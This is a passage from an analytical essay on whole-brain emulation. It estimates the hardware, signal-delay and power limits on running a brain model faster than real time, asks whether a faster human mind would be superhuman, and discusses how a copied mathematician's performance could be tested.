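| 0.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 40 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

The speed of a brain model on such chips therefore means little unless its firing rate is also given. Human cortical neurons often average 0.5 to 4 spikes a second at rest. If the neurons in the fly network fired at those rates, this hardware would run it ten times faster than real time at the low end of the range and slightly faster than real time at the high end. At an average of 10 spikes a second, it would run slower than real time.

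The model makes a simplification: many synapses onto a given neuron have equal strength. Wang and colleagues made the network fit by storing one entry on the chip for all of them. If the simulated fly could learn, synapses that started out equal would soon differ and need separate entries, so the model would need more chips.

### Larger networks run slower

The Fudan network of 86 billion neurons is the best-documented attempt at human scale. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, ran it on 14,012 graphics processors. Simulating one second of brain activity took 65 seconds when the neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, 79 seconds when they fired 15 times, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times. At the fastest of these speeds, simulating an hour of brain activity would take nearly three days.

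Even these speeds depended on a simplified model of the brain. Lu and colleagues gave neurons in the cortex an average of 1,000 incoming synapses each, and those in the cerebellum 100, although they note that the number in a human brain can be as high as 10,000. The network's 47.8 trillion synapses are between a twentieth and a half of the usual estimates for the brain. The model also had no signal delays and couldn't learn. The team attributes the model's low speed to memory access and the volume of spikes passing between processors, and says these two limits also kept them from using a more realistic number of synapses.

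A model of the macaque monkey's visual cortex falls between the microcircuit and the human-scale network in both size and speed:

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical microcircuit | 77,000 | 300 million | 4 Graphcore chips | 22.7 |
| Macaque visual cortex | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 graphics processors | 1/15 |
| Human-scale network | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics processors | 1/65 to 1/119 |

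The macaque figure comes from Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*. They also estimate that JUPITER, a supercomputer at Jülich in Germany, could hold a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as in a human cortex, but they did not run that network. Their largest simulation had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, on 1,024 graphics processors of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. For larger networks, they had four processors each build their own small share of the network and measured how much memory that took, without simulating any activity.

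Their main advance was faster network setup, which took 55 seconds for the macaque model instead of 686. The simulation itself ran at almost the same speed as before.

In September 2026, Feng, Lyu and colleagues reported in *CerebroSim* that they had run a network with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They give the running time, about 2,900 seconds, but not how much brain time it covered, so readers cannot calculate a speed-up factor. They do show how speed depends on the number of nodes.

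Little speed is lost if the network grows along with the machine. When Feng and colleagues made both 128 times larger, efficiency fell only to 91 per cent. Making a network of fixed size run faster is harder. The whole-brain network ran almost four times as fast on four times as many nodes. A network half that size sped up by a similar amount when the nodes were first quadrupled, but then doubling them made it only about one and a half times as fast. By then each node had so little to compute that it spent more of its time waiting for spikes. The Graphcore network was already past this point, and adding chips slowed it down.

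A human-scale network is therefore a better candidate for acceleration than the small networks that hold the records, because it has enough computation to use far more processors, but it would need a very large machine. Feng and colleagues saved memory by not storing the synapses. Whenever a neuron fires, their program regenerates its connections from a formula that always produces the same random numbers. This works for a network with random wiring, but an emulation would have to store a particular person's synapses and change them as that person learned. The Graphcore run fit 300 million synapses on four chips. At that density, storing 100 trillion would take about 1.3 million chips.

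### The delay that no machine can avoid

Even a perfect computer has to move signals from one place to another, and this sets a physical limit on speed. The calculation here uses round numbers to show how the limit works. Suppose an axon connects two neurons 0.1 metres apart and carries spikes at 10 metres a second. A spike then takes 10 milliseconds to arrive. In a machine 30 metres across, a signal travelling at 2 × 10^8 metres a second needs 150 nanoseconds to get from one end to the other. If the model ran so fast that 10 milliseconds of brain time took less than 150 nanoseconds, the spike would arrive too late. The speed-up factor therefore can't exceed the ratio of the two travel times:

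$$S \le \frac{v_{\text{machine}}}{v_{\text{axon}}} \times \frac{L_{\text{brain}}}{L_{\text{machine}}} = \frac{2\times10^{8}}{10} \times \frac{0.1}{30} \approx 67{,}000$$

Here v is the speed of a signal and L is the distance it travels. The machine's signals are 20 million times faster than the axon's but travel 300 times as far. For the fastest axons, which carry signals at 120 metres a second, the limit falls to about 5,600. A machine a tenth of the size would raise either limit tenfold.

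The limit is tighter if engineers place neighbouring neurons far apart in the machine. The shortest delay in the cortical microcircuit is 0.1 milliseconds. If two neurons with that delay were at opposite ends of the 30-metre machine, the speed-up factor couldn't exceed about 670. Engineers can avoid this by keeping neighbours on the same chip. The brain's wiring makes this easier because, as Golosio and colleagues point out, many connections in the cortex reach only a fraction of a millimetre and few neurons send spikes to distant areas.

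Real machines are still far from the speed-of-light limit. On LineShine, a message takes 1.07 microseconds to make one network hop, long enough for a signal to travel more than 200 metres along a cable. A program that had to wait for one such hop in every 0.1-millisecond step of simulated time could run at most 93 times as fast as real time, even if all its other work took no time.

Programs can avoid some of this waiting. In the network Feng and colleagues ran, a spike is due to arrive an average of about 76 steps after it leaves. Their program first sends the spikes that are due soon and moves the rest while the processors do other work. With this method and a simpler way of distributing spikes, the whole simulation ran 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as it did with standard communication software.

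### The power it would take

A rough estimate of the power comes from multiplying the energy per synaptic event by the number of events. Schöfmann and colleagues measured 13 nanojoules per event. If a human brain has 10^14 synapses and each receives one spike a second, there are 10^14 events a second:

$$13\times10^{-9}\ \text{joules} \times 10^{14}\ \text{per second} = 1.3\times10^{6}\ \text{watts}$$

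Running the model in real time would therefore take 1.3 megawatts, and running it a thousand times faster would take 1.3 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Rhodes and colleagues estimate that the human cortex uses about 12 watts.

The estimate could easily be too low. With 10^15 synapses and the microcircuit's average of 3.2 spikes a second, running in real time would take 42 megawatts. The 13 nanojoules also cover only the chips, not cooling or the rest of the computer. A network spread over a million chips would probably use more energy per event, because its spikes would travel further.

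On this estimate, running the model faster takes more power but the same total energy for a given amount of thinking. A simulated year takes about 11 gigawatt-hours, whether the machine finishes it in a year or in nine hours. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $1.1 million, which might be a reasonable price for a year of an outstanding mathematician's work. But the nine-hour machine would draw a thousand times as much power while it ran, and would need far more hardware.

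### Limits of physics and limits of present machines

The speed of light and the minimum energy for erasing information are physical limits. That minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit at room temperature, and the Graphcore chips use more than four trillion times as much, 13 nanojoules, for each synaptic event. The brain shows that much lower energy use is possible. If the cortex handles about 10^14 events a second on 12 watts, it uses roughly 100,000 times less energy per event than these chips. Their energy use, slow memory lookups, overhead on short messages and small memory are therefore limits of today's chips rather than physical limits.

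BrainScaleS-2, a chip from Heidelberg University, uses analogue circuits that behave like neurons but run about a thousand times faster than living ones. Fast connections among a great many neurons are evidently harder to build than the fast neurons themselves. Each neuron circuit on the chip has only 256 synapses, and Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the cortical microcircuit would need more than 2,000 of the chips.

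Bostrom's examples of speed superintelligence use speedups of 10,000 and a million times. Together, the delay and power calculations give the hardware size and power that these speedups would require. The sizes assume that a spike takes 10 milliseconds to cross the brain, and the power figures assume 13 nanojoules per event.

| Speed-up factor | Largest possible machine | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 kilometres across | 1.3 megawatts |
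| 1,000 | 2 kilometres | 1.3 gigawatts |
| 10,000 | 200 metres | 13 gigawatts |
| 1,000,000 | 2 metres | 1.3 terawatts |

A speedup of 1,000 times looks physically possible, though extremely expensive with present chips. A speedup of a million times would require a machine 2 metres across that used more than a third of the world's electricity. To bring its power down to 100 kilowatts, engineers would have to cut the energy per event to about a hundredth of what the brain uses. That energy would still be far above the minimum for erasing a bit, so the machine isn't clearly physically impossible, but no one has a design for it.

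All these calculations and measurements concern networks of point neurons. Nobody has shown that such a network can emulate even a worm, and more detailed models run much more slowly on the same hardware. Feng and colleagues mention a mouse cortex simulation that modeled 9 million neurons in biophysical detail on 145,728 nodes of the supercomputer Fugaku, or about 62 neurons per node. In the Fudan network, a single graphics processor could hold up to 61 million point neurons.

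Much of the extra computation in a detailed model is inside each neuron, so additional processors can share it without sending more spikes. Greater detail would therefore increase the hardware and power needed more than the delays. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a model with ion channels and several parts per neuron needs 10,000 times as much processing as one that treats each neuron as a single unit. A machine that could run the simpler model at 1,000 times real time would run the detailed one at a tenth of real time. If power rose in proportion to processing, running the detailed model in real time would take 13 gigawatts.

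## Whether a faster human mind would be a superhuman one

Suppose engineers overcame these hardware limits and ran a faithful emulation of an outstanding mathematician at 1,000 times real time. The copy would have all of her abilities and no new ones. According to step 5 of the emulation argument, it would still outperform every human.

### Whether speed counts

Speed is part of performance in many contests. If two firms arrive at the same design, one in a day and the other in ten years, the faster firm wins. An emulation that did a decade's work in a day would have to run about 3,650 times as fast as a human brain, and no person could compete with it on a task that both could finish by thinking. Bostrom's general definition of superintelligence, as *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* gives it, is also based on performance. It requires an intellect to do far better than humans in almost every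 domain, whether the advantage comes from better ideas or quicker ones.

In his reply to critics, Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second as much as the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years. He thinks it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs, even if its algorithms were hardly better than ours. To match it, emulations of those geniuses would have to run about 160 million times faster than real time. By the delay calculation for a sped-up brain, each emulation would have to fit inside a machine little more than a centimetre across, so the example illustrates the value of speed but doesn't describe something anyone could build.

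In his 2010 paper, Chalmers assumed without argument that speed and intelligence are independent, so that making a system faster and changing nothing else does not make it more intelligent. This assumption keeps his question from having a trivial answer, because otherwise anyone could make a machine more intelligent by buying a faster processor.

Without extra speed, an emulation's performance is limited to that of the brain it copies. Chalmers calls a method of creating intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably extendible, since programmers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Biological reproduction already creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, and emulation is similar. An early emulation might lose track of an argument, and a better scan might fix that,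 but once the copy performs as well as the original, greater accuracy won't improve its performance further.

To get more than a faster human mind, engineers would have to alter the emulation, study it to learn how brains work, or have fast emulations design some other kind of AI. Chalmers thinks emulation could help a great deal in these ways but would not be enough on its own.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012) asks whether the faster of two programs is more intelligent if both always give the same answers. He points out that humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, and that these differences are not only differences in speed. On some tasks, speed can't improve on the best possible performance. For example, a player who knows the perfect strategy for noughts and crosses can't play better by thinking faster. But many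 programs, including chess programs, give better answers when they have more time to compute, so Hutter finds it hard to separate speed from intelligence clearly. Chalmers agrees, and suggests distinguishing faster hardware from better algorithms and then simply choosing which to call an increase in intelligence.

Defenders of the emulation argument can accept either choice, because their conclusion is about cognitive performance. An objection on the technology writer Kevin Kelly's website, The Technium, is that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has more than one dimension. Defenders can avoid this objection by comparing the copy with people one task at a time, as Chalmers suggests. But the copy may be unable to do some tasks no matter how much extra time it has.

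### A dog with a thousand years to think

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called a human-equivalent mind running at high speed "weakly superhuman". Strong superhumanity would be something more, though he found it hard to say exactly what. To show the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running very fast and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He added that cleverly rewiring the dog's mind first might change the result.

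Bostrom (1997) returned to the dog example four years later on an internet mailing list. In *Genius dogs*, he asked whether a human or dog brain would become a superintelligence if it ran fast enough. Sandberg (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, distinguished qualitative intelligence, the ability to find good solutions, from quantitative intelligence, the ability to solve many problems in a given time. Speed increases only the second, so an uploaded dog would still be a dog after thousands of years. Hal Finney, quoted by Hara Ra (1997), had similarly argued that an average person would never come up with general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long they thought.

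Bostrom proposed a way around this. A person of normal intelligence with enough scrap paper, time and patience could carry out any computer program by hand, so a fast enough person could run a superintelligent program. He thought even dogs could do it if someone trained twenty poodles to press a paw in response to coloured lights, uploaded them, and had them carry out the steps of a Turing machine. The majority would decide each step, because the dogs wouldn't all get bored at the same moment.

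Sandberg replied that the intelligence in such a system is no more in the dogs than ours is in single neurons. The genius would come from a program that somebody else had to supply. The method would also be hopelessly slow. Sandberg and Bostrom later estimated that a model of individual neurons needs 10^18 operations for each second of brain time. A person doing one operation a second would take about 32 billion years to simulate that second. Even sped up a million times, the person would take about 32,000 years.

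The dog illustrates that more time can't supply every ability, but it is a poor guide to what humans could do with more time, because it can't write anything down. A person can record a result, check it the next day and build on it the next year. Human brains have probably changed little in the past 10,000 years, yet in that time people went from the first farms to quantum mechanics. That progress took many different people, who corrected and surprised one another, and a single sped-up mathematician would have the time without that variety of people.

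### Tasks limited by time and by ability

Suppose that in each year of work on a hard problem, the mathematician has a chance p of finding the key idea. Her chance of finding it within T years is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^T$$

If p is one in 1,000, she has about a 4 per cent chance of success in a 40-year career. A copy that worked for 1,000 subjective years, which would take one calendar year at a speed-up factor of 1,000, would have a 63 per cent chance. But if she could never have had the idea, p and P are both zero at any speed. The formula also overstates the copy's chances because it treats each year as an independent attempt, whereas someone who has failed for 50 years may only be trying the same approaches again.

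Tasks differ in how much a thousandfold speed-up would help with them:

| What limits the task | Example | Effect of the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking time | Checking a 500-page proof | Finishes up to 1,000 times sooner |
| Ability | Finding an idea the original could never have had | None |
| A best possible result | Playing noughts and crosses perfectly | Quicker moves, same results |
| The outside world | Testing whether a drug extends life | Small, apart from better planning |

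Step 5 requires little more than arithmetic for tasks limited by thinking time, but speed gives no reason to expect superhuman performance on tasks limited by ability. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which of these limits applies to a hard problem. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years before he announced a proof in 1993. An observer in the sixth year couldn't have known whether he needed more time or greater ability.

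### What people do with more time

Chess players get worse when they have less time, but their relative strength changes surprisingly little. In 2004 the psychologist Bruce Burns studied blitz chess tournaments, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game. Players' performance with less than 5 per cent of the normal time predicted up to 81 per cent of the variation in their overall ratings. Strong players therefore keep much of their advantage even with little time to think, probably because they recognise good moves without a long search.

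Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon reported in 1996 that Garry Kasparov's rating was only about 100 points lower when he played about six strong opponents at once, which left him roughly a sixth of the usual time for each game. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64 per cent. If every sixfold increase in thinking time added another 100 points, a copy of a player running a thousand times faster would gain about 390 points and score about 90 per cent against the original. That would be enough to beat any human champion. But this estimate extrapolates from a sixfold difference in thinking time to a thousandfold one, and the gains would probably shrink as thinking time increased.

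Extra time also helps some people more than others. In 2004 Brent Bridgeman and colleagues estimated the effect of giving students about 50% more time per question on the SAT, the American university entrance test. On a scale from 200 to 800, verbal scores rose by less than 10 points and mathematics scores by less than 30. Students who scored 400 or lower gained nothing, while high scorers tended to gain more. This supports Finney's side of the argument, but it also supports choosing to emulate someone exceptional.

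Research depends more on time than these tests do. In 2024 Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared AI agents of the time with 61 human experts on seven machine-learning research tasks. The experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the agents. Since the agents' scores didn't fall with more time, the experts' scores must have risen at least eightfold when their time rose sixteenfold.

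Two features of the test make this result overstate how much a sped-up researcher would gain. The starting solution counted as zero, so an expert who spent the first two hours learning the code could have almost no score at that point. The 32 hours were made up of separate eight-hour attempts, mostly by different people. Some of the improvement therefore came from having several minds try the problem, which speeding up one mind would not provide.

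These studies cover at most a few days of work and vary the time available by about twentyfold. They make it likely that a very fast copy would beat its original at chess and research, but they can't show how much a thousand years of thought would add.

### Waiting for the world

A sped-up mind would still have to wait for anything outside it that ran at normal speed. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job leaves the time for the other parts unchanged. If a fraction q of a project is thinking, and the thinking runs S times faster, the whole project runs faster by a factor of

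$$\frac{1}{(1-q) + q/S}$$

Suppose a project takes ten years, nine of thinking and one of experiments. At a speed-up factor of 1,000, the thinking takes a little over three days, but the experiments still take a year. The whole project is then 10/(1 + 0.009) ≈ 9.9 times faster. Raising the speed-up factor to a million would save only about three more days.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Overall gain at 10× | Overall gain at 1,000× | Overall gain at 1,000,000× |
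|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

In *Thinkism*, Kelly argues against a sudden explosion of progress mainly by rejecting "thinkism", his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that no amount of reading and reflection will reveal how cells age, because nobody yet has the data. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a cell's metabolism can't be sped up. Physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Computer simulations can replace some experiments, but researchers have to test the simulations against the real process, which takes as long as it always does.

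Chalmers's example of the Manhattan Project illustrates Kelly's point. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for only about 4 per cent of the project's spending. Most of the rest went on plants to produce uranium and plutonium. A being that repeated the physicists' thinking in a second would still have had to wait for the plants.

Kelly's argument is strong against the idea of instant discovery, but much weaker against step 5. A mind that finishes a project ten times sooner than the best human team has outperformed that team, and Kelly himself expects a superhuman AI to speed up science. The 90 per cent in the example could also change. Someone with centuries to plan could choose fewer, more informative experiments, or run them side by side. If better planning halved the year of waiting, the project would finish almost 20 times sooner.

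Existing data can also hold unnoticed discoveries. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson read two separate bodies of medical research and concluded that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts blood flow to the fingers. He reached this idea without a new experiment, but doctors needed one to test it, and a clinical trial published in 1989 found a benefit for some patients. If Swanson had thought faster, he could have read far more, but the patients would not have responded any sooner. Hutter argues more generally that a sped-up agent can reflect more on each observation but receives less information per unit of its own time, and that there may be a limit to how much it can do with limited information.

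*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, presents both sides of the question. It begins with a room from a Japanese cartoon in which a year passes for every day outside. Nobody inside can leave, communicate or receive supplies until the year is over. A researcher whose hard drive failed, or who needed one email answered, might lose months. With no outside critics, a team could spend the year on a bad idea. Gwern concludes that such rooms would be useful for a few things, such as urgent programming and stock-market research, but would not transform the world.

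An emulation would escape most of these restrictions. As Gwern points out, it could stay connected to the internet, switch to another task while it waited, or slow down to normal speed when it had nothing useful to do. It could also earn a dozen doctorates without growing old. Gwern suspects that people who dismiss the value of speed are picturing the sealed room.

The connection would still be slow. To a copy running 1,000 times faster than a human, a colleague who answered an email within an hour would seem to take six weeks, and a computation that ran overnight would seem to take most of a year. A modern 3-gigahertz processor would seem to run at 3 megahertz, about the clock speed of a home computer in the early 1980s. The copy could work on many projects at once while it waited, which would increase its total output but wouldn't make any one project finish sooner.

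Amdahl's law can also count in favour of a fast mind. Suppose a job takes nine hours of computing and one hour of human judgement. If the software becomes 100 times faster, the person's hour makes up 92 per cent of the new total. Gwern argues that as specialised tools improve, the slow human using them becomes the main delay, so replacing that person with something faster becomes more valuable.

### Centuries inside a year

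Running 1,000 times faster, the copy would live through 122 years, the longest documented human lifespan, in about 45 days. No psychologist has studied a mind older than that, so a claim that the copy could do a thousand years of good work in one calendar year goes far beyond any evidence about people.

The copy's first problem would be isolation. A sentence that takes three seconds to say would last 50 minutes for the copy, so it couldn't hold an ordinary conversation with anyone running at normal speed. A robot body would seem almost frozen to it. Simulated surroundings that ran at the copy's speed would solve much of this problem. Hutter notes that if minds and their surroundings speed up equally, the inhabitants notice nothing unless they can see the outside world, which appears to slow down. By Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, simulating such surroundings would add very little to the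 computation, whatever the speed.

Giving the mathematician ten companions would take another 13 gigawatts, based on the earlier estimate of 1.3 gigawatts for one simple brain model at this speed. The companions could be copies of her, but copies would share her blind spots. Different people would make better critics, although even they might not be enough. Gwern thinks a group of academics who shut themselves away for a thousand years would very likely produce nothing of value.

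Vinge expected a weakly superhuman mind to "burn out in a few weeks of outside time". His example was a mind running a million times faster than its captors, which would experience three weeks as more than 57,000 years. A mind running 1,000 times faster would need 57 calendar years to experience as much, so his warning leaves plenty of time for useful work. Elsewhere in the essay he set a tighter limit, writing that a mind whose capacity never grew would look like "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. He offered no evidence for either figure.

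It is unclear whether limited memory would cause such a decline. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated that a person retains about a billion bits in a lifetime. The brain has at least 100,000 synapses for each of those bits, so a thousand years of memories might fit, but nobody knows how much each synapse can hold without disturbing other memories. Fixed habits could become a problem long before storage runs out. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson expects emulations to become less flexible as they gain experience, and eventually to retire from competitive work.

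The operators could keep the copy from living a very long life by saving its state at the start and returning to it. For instance, they could run the mathematician for 30 subjective years, or 11 calendar days, have her write up her results, and then start again from the saved copy. Each new run would read the notes left by the earlier ones. Human generations pass on knowledge in the same way, and in both cases the reading accumulates. If each run added a year of reading for the next, the thirty-first run, which would start less than a year after the project began, would spend all its 30 years catching up. Good summaries would delay that point, as textbooks do, but some skills are hard to put into words, and every new run would have to learn them again.

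Operators could also pause the copy whenever it was waiting for an experiment. A year-long experiment would still take a year, but the wait would seem instantaneous to the copy, which would not get lonely or age while paused.

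## What a working emulation would establish

### Whether the argument is circular

Anyone who expects an emulation to perform like its original must already believe that a computer can reproduce what the brain does. Critics can therefore call the emulation argument circular, because its premise already includes its conclusion that human-level performance is computable.

The prospect of emulation isn't evidence that human-level cognitive performance is computable, because imagining a successful copy doesn't make success more likely. People who work on emulation don't treat its feasibility as settled. Sandberg (2014), who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, called it "possibly not even feasible in theory". Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, see no fundamental obstacle, but they take feasibility as an axiom so that they can discuss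 testing. Their proposals are useful if emulation is feasible, but they aren't evidence that it is.

Still, the conclusion of any valid argument is in some sense already in its premises. This circularity is a problem only when the conclusion is the sole reason for believing the premises, and there are other reasons to believe these. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations reproduced the spike, noise limits how precisely a neuron can compute, and researchers used the fly's wiring to predict which neurons move its proboscis. None of these findings depends on assuming that a whole human brain is computable.

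The prospect of emulation is useful because it breaks one large question into smaller ones. It is hard to investigate whether a machine could ever think as well as a great mathematician, but laboratories can find out whether a neuron model predicts a living neuron's spikes, whether a scan reveals the strength of a synapse, and how long a chip takes to deliver a signal. Chalmers sets out his arguments as numbered premises so that readers can see what an opponent has to deny and what would follow from denying it.

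A working emulation would provide direct evidence, so researchers would no longer have to infer from separate findings that the whole thing should work.

### A program that fits in a computer

A mathematician's performance is computable in a trivial sense. A program could store everything she ever says and writes in a lookup table, which pairs each input with a ready-made output. Even Penrose could accept this, because playing back a record takes no ability.

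A table that also held her replies to everything she was never asked would resemble Block's conversation machine, which is too large for anyone to build. An examiner using 26 letters and a space could type 27^1000, or about 10^1431, different messages of 1,000 characters. Nearly all of them would be gibberish. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that ordinary English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, which would leave about 2^1000 sensible messages, or 10^301, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

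An emulation would be tiny by comparison. An assessment from 2026, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates that describing each of 170 trillion synapses would take about 100 bits, or 2 petabytes in total. Even if a table of that size needed only one bit for each reply, the share of sensible messages it could cover would be

$$\frac{1.7\times10^{16}}{10^{301}} \approx 10^{-285}$$

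An examiner who picked messages at random would never pick one that had a stored reply. If a program of this size kept answering new questions as the mathematician would have, it would have to be working out the answers.

The useful result would therefore be that a program of practical size, running in a practical amount of time, matches her on problems nobody prepared it for. This is stronger than formal computability in one respect, since a lookup table wouldn't count, but weaker in another, since no finite set of tests can rule out that she would have done something uncomputable on the next problem. That gap matters to a logician, but it makes little difference to step 5, because any real contest also has a finite number of problems.

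### What success and failure would show

A successful emulation would show that the parts and rules in the program were sufficient for the performance, but not that they were all necessary, since a simpler program might have done as well. If the emulation ran on analogue chips, it would show that an artificial device can match a person, but somebody would still have to reproduce its behaviour on a digital computer to show that the performance was computable.

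A working emulation wouldn't show that the mind is nothing but computation, just as a computer's ability to predict the tides doesn't show that the sea is computing. Some philosophers deny that an emulation would be conscious but expect it to perform well, so good performance wouldn't refute them.

The emulation also wouldn't explain how the mathematician thinks. Her emulators might have 2 petabytes of data about her synapses without knowing why she is good at number theory. But the emulation would be an ideal experimental subject, because they could record every neuron at once, switch off any group of them, and repeat the experiment from exactly the same starting state. That work might lead to an explanation, though probably not quickly.

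An emulation that ran in real time would not show how much faster it could run. Linssen and Koene write that, given enough computing power, an emulation could "almost trivially" run at any speed. Timings of existing brain models make this doubtful, since the fastest one slowed down when its makers spread it over more chips.

Failure would be much harder to interpret, because the fault could lie in the scan, the model or the simulated body. Let C be the claim that human performance is computable, and let r be the chance that a particular attempt succeeds if C is true. If every attempt must fail when C is false, then after one failure the probability of C is

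$$P(C \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{P(C)\,(1-r)}{P(C)\,(1-r) + 1 - P(C)}$$

Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident in C, and a crude first attempt at emulation fails. If the attempt had only a 5 per cent chance of success even assuming C is true, her confidence should fall to 89.5 per cent. If researchers had already emulated mouse and monkey brains, so that the chance was 90 per cent, her confidence should fall to 47 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a failure is only weak evidence against C until there are independent reasons to trust the method.

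Schons argues that the crawling worm is unusually hard to record, in reply to critics who often cite the lack of a worm emulation. The worm's head is 50 micrometres wide and swings nearly twice that distance every second, while its body twists into shapes that no current tracking algorithm can follow. With so much data missing, r has been close to zero, so 40 years without a worm emulation is very weak evidence about C.

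I don't think defenders can rely on this reply indefinitely. If they blame the scan after every failure, however good the scan was, no experiment could count against their view. They should agree in advance on what an adequate scan would contain.

### Testing a copied mathematician

Even a model that counts as an emulation can be inaccurate, so someone would have to test the copy's performance as well as inspect its design. Linssen and Koene propose a large set of tests covering the network's activity, ordinary cognitive skills, personal memories and the person's own field of expertise. They want the copy's scores to match the original's rather than be as high as possible, so a copy of a dyslexic person should also be dyslexic. They consider even a comprehensive set of tests "necessary, but not sufficient". There is also no agreement on which tests to include or what scores would be good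 enough.

The obvious first test uses unseen problems. The mathematician has to take her tests before the scan, so the copy might remember her answers. Testers could avoid this by randomly splitting a large collection of problems in half, one half for her and the other for the copy.

Testers would also need many problems. Suppose she solves 60 out of 100 and the copy solves 55 out of a different 100. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 14 percentage points, so the copy might be as good as she is or noticeably worse. To reduce that margin to 3 points, each would have to attempt about 2,000 problems. This is possible with puzzles that take ten minutes, but not with research problems that take months. For her best work, testers would have to rely on a few cases and on judges who didn't know which proofs came from the copy.

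Testers could use a person's memories to distinguish a copy of her brain from a good imitation of her. Before the scan, she could write down memories that she had never recorded or told anyone, and seal them. The testers would then ask the copy, her closest friends and a language model trained on everything she had published about those memories. The copy should do far better than the others. It should also say it has forgotten what she had forgotten. Her mistakes would be especially useful evidence. A correct fact might have leaked from another source, but only a copy of her memory is likely to give the same wrong colour for her first bicycle.

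Tests of ordinary behaviour can't always separate a correct model from a wrong one, because different models can fit the same recordings. Testers could therefore also measure how the mathematician's performance changed after a sleepless night, a dose of caffeine, or magnetic pulses that briefly disrupt part of the cortex, and then simulate the same interventions in the emulation. A network trained only to imitate her answers probably wouldn't fail in the way she did. This works only for interventions at a scale that the emulation represents, so caffeine, which acts by blocking receptors, couldn't be used to test a model without them.

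Tests of an emulation would have to last for months. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a human emulation with fixed synapses might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. Small errors in the rules for how synapses change would be harder to notice. The copy might seem like the same person at first, then drift as someone does on long-term medication, with changes in learning, mood and personality. Testers could teach it an unfamiliar branch of mathematics and see whether it learned as the original person had learned similar subjects. Linssen and Koene recommend an initial round of tests soon after the copy starts running, because life as an emulation could change anyone's goals and personality. Differences that appear later might be a natural reaction to that life rather than an error.

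Finally, testers would have to show that the copy's skill came from the scan. The worm connectome that appeared to walk a virtual fly shows how easily a trained add-on can do the work instead. Engineers could fix the settings of all added software before loading the scan, then make the following changes:

| Change | Result if the skill is in the scan | Result if the skill is in the added software |
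|---|---|---|
| Load a scan of someone who knows no advanced mathematics | The system can't do advanced mathematics | It still proves theorems |
| Shuffle the connections between neurons | Performance collapses | Performance hardly changes |
| Replace the added software with a simpler version | Speech or movement may get worse, but the mathematics survives | The mathematics gets worse |

The first test is the most informative, because a shuffled brain might fail only because it sends the other software nonsense, while a second intact brain should work normally but have different abilities.

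These controls would be especially important for a digital twin. The Brighter Side News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* describes a review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick. Zhang's team expects human twins to combine detailed maps of small regions, statistical estimates for larger areas, and scans of the living person that are too coarse to show synapses. Most of the fine detail would therefore not come from that person. But a twin would have an advantage over an emulation made from preserved tissue, because the original would still be alive to take the same tests.

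### What AI systems already show

In 2010 Chalmers listed emulation, artificial evolution, direct programming and machine learning among the possible routes to human-level AI. Machine learning has advanced furthest. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, at Go, a game with about 10^170 legal positions, far too many for a lookup table to store.

Language models have since reached expert level on written problems. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model answered about 78 per cent of a set of difficult science questions correctly, while experts with doctorates in the relevant fields averaged about 70 per cent. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind model solved five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad within the contestants' time limit, enough for a gold medal, which about 11 per cent of the contestants won. Later models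 have improved on these results.

High scores can exaggerate what a system can do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, after which the best systems score too close to the maximum to be told apart. (Language models wrote most of the study's first draft, and human researchers checked and revised it.) It also reports that questions from widely used benchmarks have turned up in training data, so a model may partly be recalling answers instead of working them out. New Olympiad problems largely avoid this, but they have definite answers and take only hours. It is much harder to test whether a system can choose a good research problem and pursue it for years.

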